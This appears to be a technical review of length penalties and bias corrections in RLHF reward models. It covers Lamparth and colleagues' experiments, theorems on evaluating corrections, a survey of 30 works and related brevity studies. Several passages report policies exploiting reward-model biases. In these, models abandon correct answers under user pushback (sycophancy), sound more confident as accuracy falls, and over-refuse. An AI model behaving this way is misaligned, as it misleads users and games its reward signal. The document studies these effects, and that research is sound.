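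The formula for the optimal policy gives the size of such side effects. Let $f$ be any measurable feature of an answer, and $\alpha$ the charge per token. Differentiating the average of $f$ with respect to $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{d\alpha} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, L)}{\beta},$$

where both sides refer to the policy's answers to a single prompt. If confident answers tend to be shorter, the covariance is negative and the penalty raises confidence. If correct answers tend to be longer, the same penalty lowers accuracy. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a question are correct, and the correct ones average four tokens more than the wrong ones. The covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 1$, so with $\beta = 0.02$, a charge of only 0.001 per token lowers accuracy by about 5 points.

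Lamparth and colleagues describe the mechanism as optimisation pressure moving from length to a correlated feature. But the formula has no separate term for how much the reward model favours confidence, and neither does its equivalent in the simplified model they use for their proofs. Confidence only has to correlate with length for the side effect to occur, so testing the reward model for a bias towards confidence won't predict it. To predict it, a developer has to know which features vary with length in the policy's own answers.

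Reward models are unlikely to penalise a policy for dropping its hedges. In Fein and colleagues' tests, five reward models were 22.6% less accurate on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. All five also gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

### The experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model. They tried penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.08 points per token and ran each setting with four random seeds. They tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general knowledge questions. For TriviaQA, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

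| | Before training | No penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |

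AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

With the stronger penalty, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, as accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. Training without a penalty left both almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. MMLU accuracy held steady, which suggests that the policy hadn't simply lost knowledge.

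It is less clear that confidence replaced length as a way to earn reward. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence when it scored the penalised policies' answers. They also didn't count refusals. More refusals would lower TriviaQA accuracy, though they think an increase is unlikely.

The strength of the penalty matters too. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer. The weaker penalty removed that growth, and TriviaQA accuracy fell by four points, which was within the range of chance. The stronger penalty did clear harm, and it made answers 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence against penalising length too heavily than against cancelling the growth that RLHF causes. It also capped answers at 256 tokens during training, so it is weak evidence about policies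 that write thousands of tokens.

Neither penalty significantly changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When the user questioned a correct answer, the policies abandoned it 58% of the time without a penalty, and 65% and 60% of the time with the two penalties. A separate analysis of 14,375 answers by eight models had given some reason to expect an increase. The models were responding to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. But when the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable link with answer length. Lamparth and colleagues claimed in an earlier abstract that the direction of the link reversed when human and language-model judges disagreed, but the current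 version does not include this claim.

### How far does one experiment go?

A single example is enough to prove that a length penalty can cause this failure, but not to show how often it does or whether confidence is usually the feature that changes.

Lamparth and colleagues cite two pieces of supporting evidence. Miao and colleagues applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three larger models trained with PPO. One policy's win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, a different side effect that they illustrated with examples but did not measure. An independent audit of the same Skywork reward model found that it rewarded 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger language model disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from an official. The reward model clearly has other faults that a policy could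 exploit, but the audit did not measure confidence or train a policy.

### Success, substitution, overcorrection or no effect

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained with it and one trained without it. They check whether the true quality of the answers has changed, and whether any biased feature other than the intended one has changed. The combinations give five outcomes:

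| Outcome | True quality | Other biased features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Better | Unchanged |
| Success with a side effect | Better | Changed |
| Substitution | Same or worse | Changed |
| Overcorrection | Worse | Unchanged |
| No effect | Same | Unchanged |

Lamparth and colleagues classify their experiment as substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality and stated confidence as the other feature. If they hadn't measured confidence, the same runs would have looked like overcorrection.

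Overcorrection has two possible causes. The correction may be too strong. Alternatively, length may carry real information about quality, so that removing even part of its influence makes answers worse. Training with several correction strengths can tell the two apart, because some weaker correction will improve quality only in the first case. Some of the reward models described earlier score short wrong answers above long correct ones, which suggests overcorrection, but finding the cause would require training a policy against them.

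The same correction can also fall into different categories depending on the data used to fit it. A length correction fitted to human preferences may have different side effects from one fitted to a language model's preferences, even if both remove the correlation with length from their own data.

### What can scores on a fixed dataset show?

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The first theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that no score calculated from such a set can reliably distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

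The proof uses a simple example. A reward model adds up three features of an answer, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters. The correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed dataset, the three features are uncorrelated. Four developers then use this corrected reward model to train four different starting models. Their answers differ only in how length varies with confidence and quality. By the formula above, with $\beta = 1$, the effects of the correction are:

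| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four developers use the same reward model, correction and dataset, so their scores are the same. The outcomes differ because the developers start from different models, and the dataset contains no information about those models.

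In the third row, confidence falls, so no other bias has replaced length. The row still counts as "substitution" because the definition includes a change in either direction. The theorem doesn't depend on counting decreases, since a covariance of −0.5 would make confidence rise instead.

Fixed datasets can still be useful despite the theorem. If the answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known, a developer can reweight them to estimate what the trained policy will do, although this works badly if training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. Scores on unrelated data can also help predict policy quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with policy quality after PPO, and 0.75 when the reward model was only used to select the best of several answers. Those tests used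 another reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality.

The second theorem is that measurements on the trained policies' own answers are enough to determine the category of outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the table of outcomes gives the category once a developer knows how true quality and each tracked feature have changed. But true quality is hard to measure, and researchers usually have only a substitute, such as TriviaQA accuracy or a judge's verdict. The result also covers only the features that the developer tracks, and only their averages. If half of the answers become more confident and half less, the average may not change.

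The second theorem also applies to R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO, because it compares two policies regardless of how they were trained. The first theorem is harder to carry over. Lamparth and colleagues prove a version for corrections applied to a DPO policy's implicit reward after training. They expect the same to hold for methods that change the loss, but do not give a separate proof.

### Re-testing calibration and the linear probe

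Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published methods on five reward models to see whether a correction can look successful on pooled data and still fail in use. Post-hoc calibration subtracts the average score at each length, and Fein and colleagues' linear probe removes a direction representing wordiness. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose the one it scored highest.

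The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The last two columns give the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen with each correction against answers chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
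| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration cut the average correlation with length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but it made all three Skywork models favour shorter answers when comparing answers to the same prompt. The probe moved every correlation towards zero, but with the Allen AI model, the answers chosen using the probe did worse than those chosen without correction.

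On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, calibration instead made the four newer reward models favour longer answers. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen AI model and changed by less than a point with the other four. The probe raised accuracy with the old DeBERTa model from 32.8% to 36.4% and hardly affected accuracy with the rest.

These results support the claim that a pooled correlation is a poor test, but they are weaker evidence about which method is better. Lamparth, Fein and a third co-author had also helped develop the probe, which they fitted to long and short answers to the same prompt, so it suits a test that compares such answers. They used calibration at its default strength. Most of the differences in win rate are small, and no policy was trained. The earlier DPO results, in which calibration raised length-controlled win rates by 7 to 10 points, therefore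 still stand, although those experiments did not look for side effects on confidence.

### The survey of 30 works

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reports enough to show success as they define it. Five show quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these, calibration and the probe, the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve report better answers from a trained policy or from using the corrected reward to select answers, but don't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

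One of the five is Park and colleagues' R-DPO. On the Reddit summaries with $\beta = 0.05$, the length term lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called this drop not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. With 256 answers per model, an 11-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports Lamparth and colleagues' estimate for that one comparison. But Park and colleagues tested several settings, and the judge's preference for longer answers may explain part of the drop.

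The survey records what researchers measured, so it can't show how often their methods failed. Most of the surveyed works predate the proposed standard, though one of their methods may meet it. The most relevant gap is that none of them measured how confident the policy's answers sound, even though reward models are known to score confident answers higher.

### Can a gain outweigh a side effect?

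Many corrections seem to improve answers overall. Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs and Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve both raised raw and length-controlled win rates while shortening answers. Among the survey's other examples, RRM, which adds training pairs with mismatched prompts and answers, raised a Gemma 2 9B policy's length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% with shorter answers. CROME, which also adds training pairs, raised the same measure from 52.4% to 59.9%. In a separate test where the reward model chose among several answers, CROME increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

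Lamparth and colleagues allow for this in their second category, where quality improves despite a change in another feature. A developer might reasonably accept slightly more refusals in return for much better answers. But a higher win rate doesn't prove that the exchange was worthwhile. A language-model judge may rate confident answers more highly, and AlpacaEval corrects only for length, and does so incompletely. In one experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, changing only the length a model was told to write moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

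*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a counterexample. Its method corrects several biases together. For each feature, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, it reduces the influence of one direction in the reward model's internal representation, much as the linear probe does for wordiness. It sets the strength of each correction separately, choosing the value that changes the scores most without losing more than a set amount of accuracy on held-out preferences. For each new dataset, it selects up to four corrections, based on how strongly the scores vary with each feature and how much each correction would change them.

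They then trained two policies with GRPO, including the Llama model that Lamparth and colleagues used. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the answers.

| Policy and reward | Quality, 1–10 | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Original reward model | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Corrected reward model | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |
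| Qwen3 4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Corrected reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |

With the corrected reward model, both policies wrote shorter and less sycophantic answers, and their judged quality was the same or better. Correcting for length therefore doesn't have to make another bias worse. But these results don't cover factual accuracy or stated confidence, the two measures that got worse in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. A general quality score could fail to detect a decline in either, just as MMLU did in that experiment.

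### Are shorter answers less accurate?

Evidence from outside reward modelling is mixed. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, found that most models gave more false information when told to answer concisely. Its judges were language models, which may prefer longer answers, so the researchers checked 100 verdicts by hand, 50 from concise cases and 50 from the others. They found three errors in each group, which makes it unlikely that the judges' length bias explains the result.

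An instruction to be brief shortens some models' answers much more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), such an instruction cut large models' median answer by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' answers by only 15%. When two models' accuracy losses under the same instruction are compared, one model may therefore have shortened its answers far more than the other.

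Training for brevity has sometimes barely reduced accuracy. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) used SimPO to train reasoning models to prefer their shorter answers. Length fell by 30–60% without a significant loss of accuracy. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, which had been much longer than correct ones. In the earlier formula, this is a negative covariance between correctness and length, the case where favouring short answers does least harm.

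Rewarding accuracy can also shorten answers as a by-product. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) based the reward on whether an answer was factually correct according to retrieved documents. Training cut the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The share of claims that were correct therefore rose from 29% to 63%. A per-token penalty, by contrast, does not favour removing false claims before true ones.

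Tests can miss a loss of quality from shorter answers. In April 2026, Anthropic told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained about the assistant, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and on one of them the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after its release.
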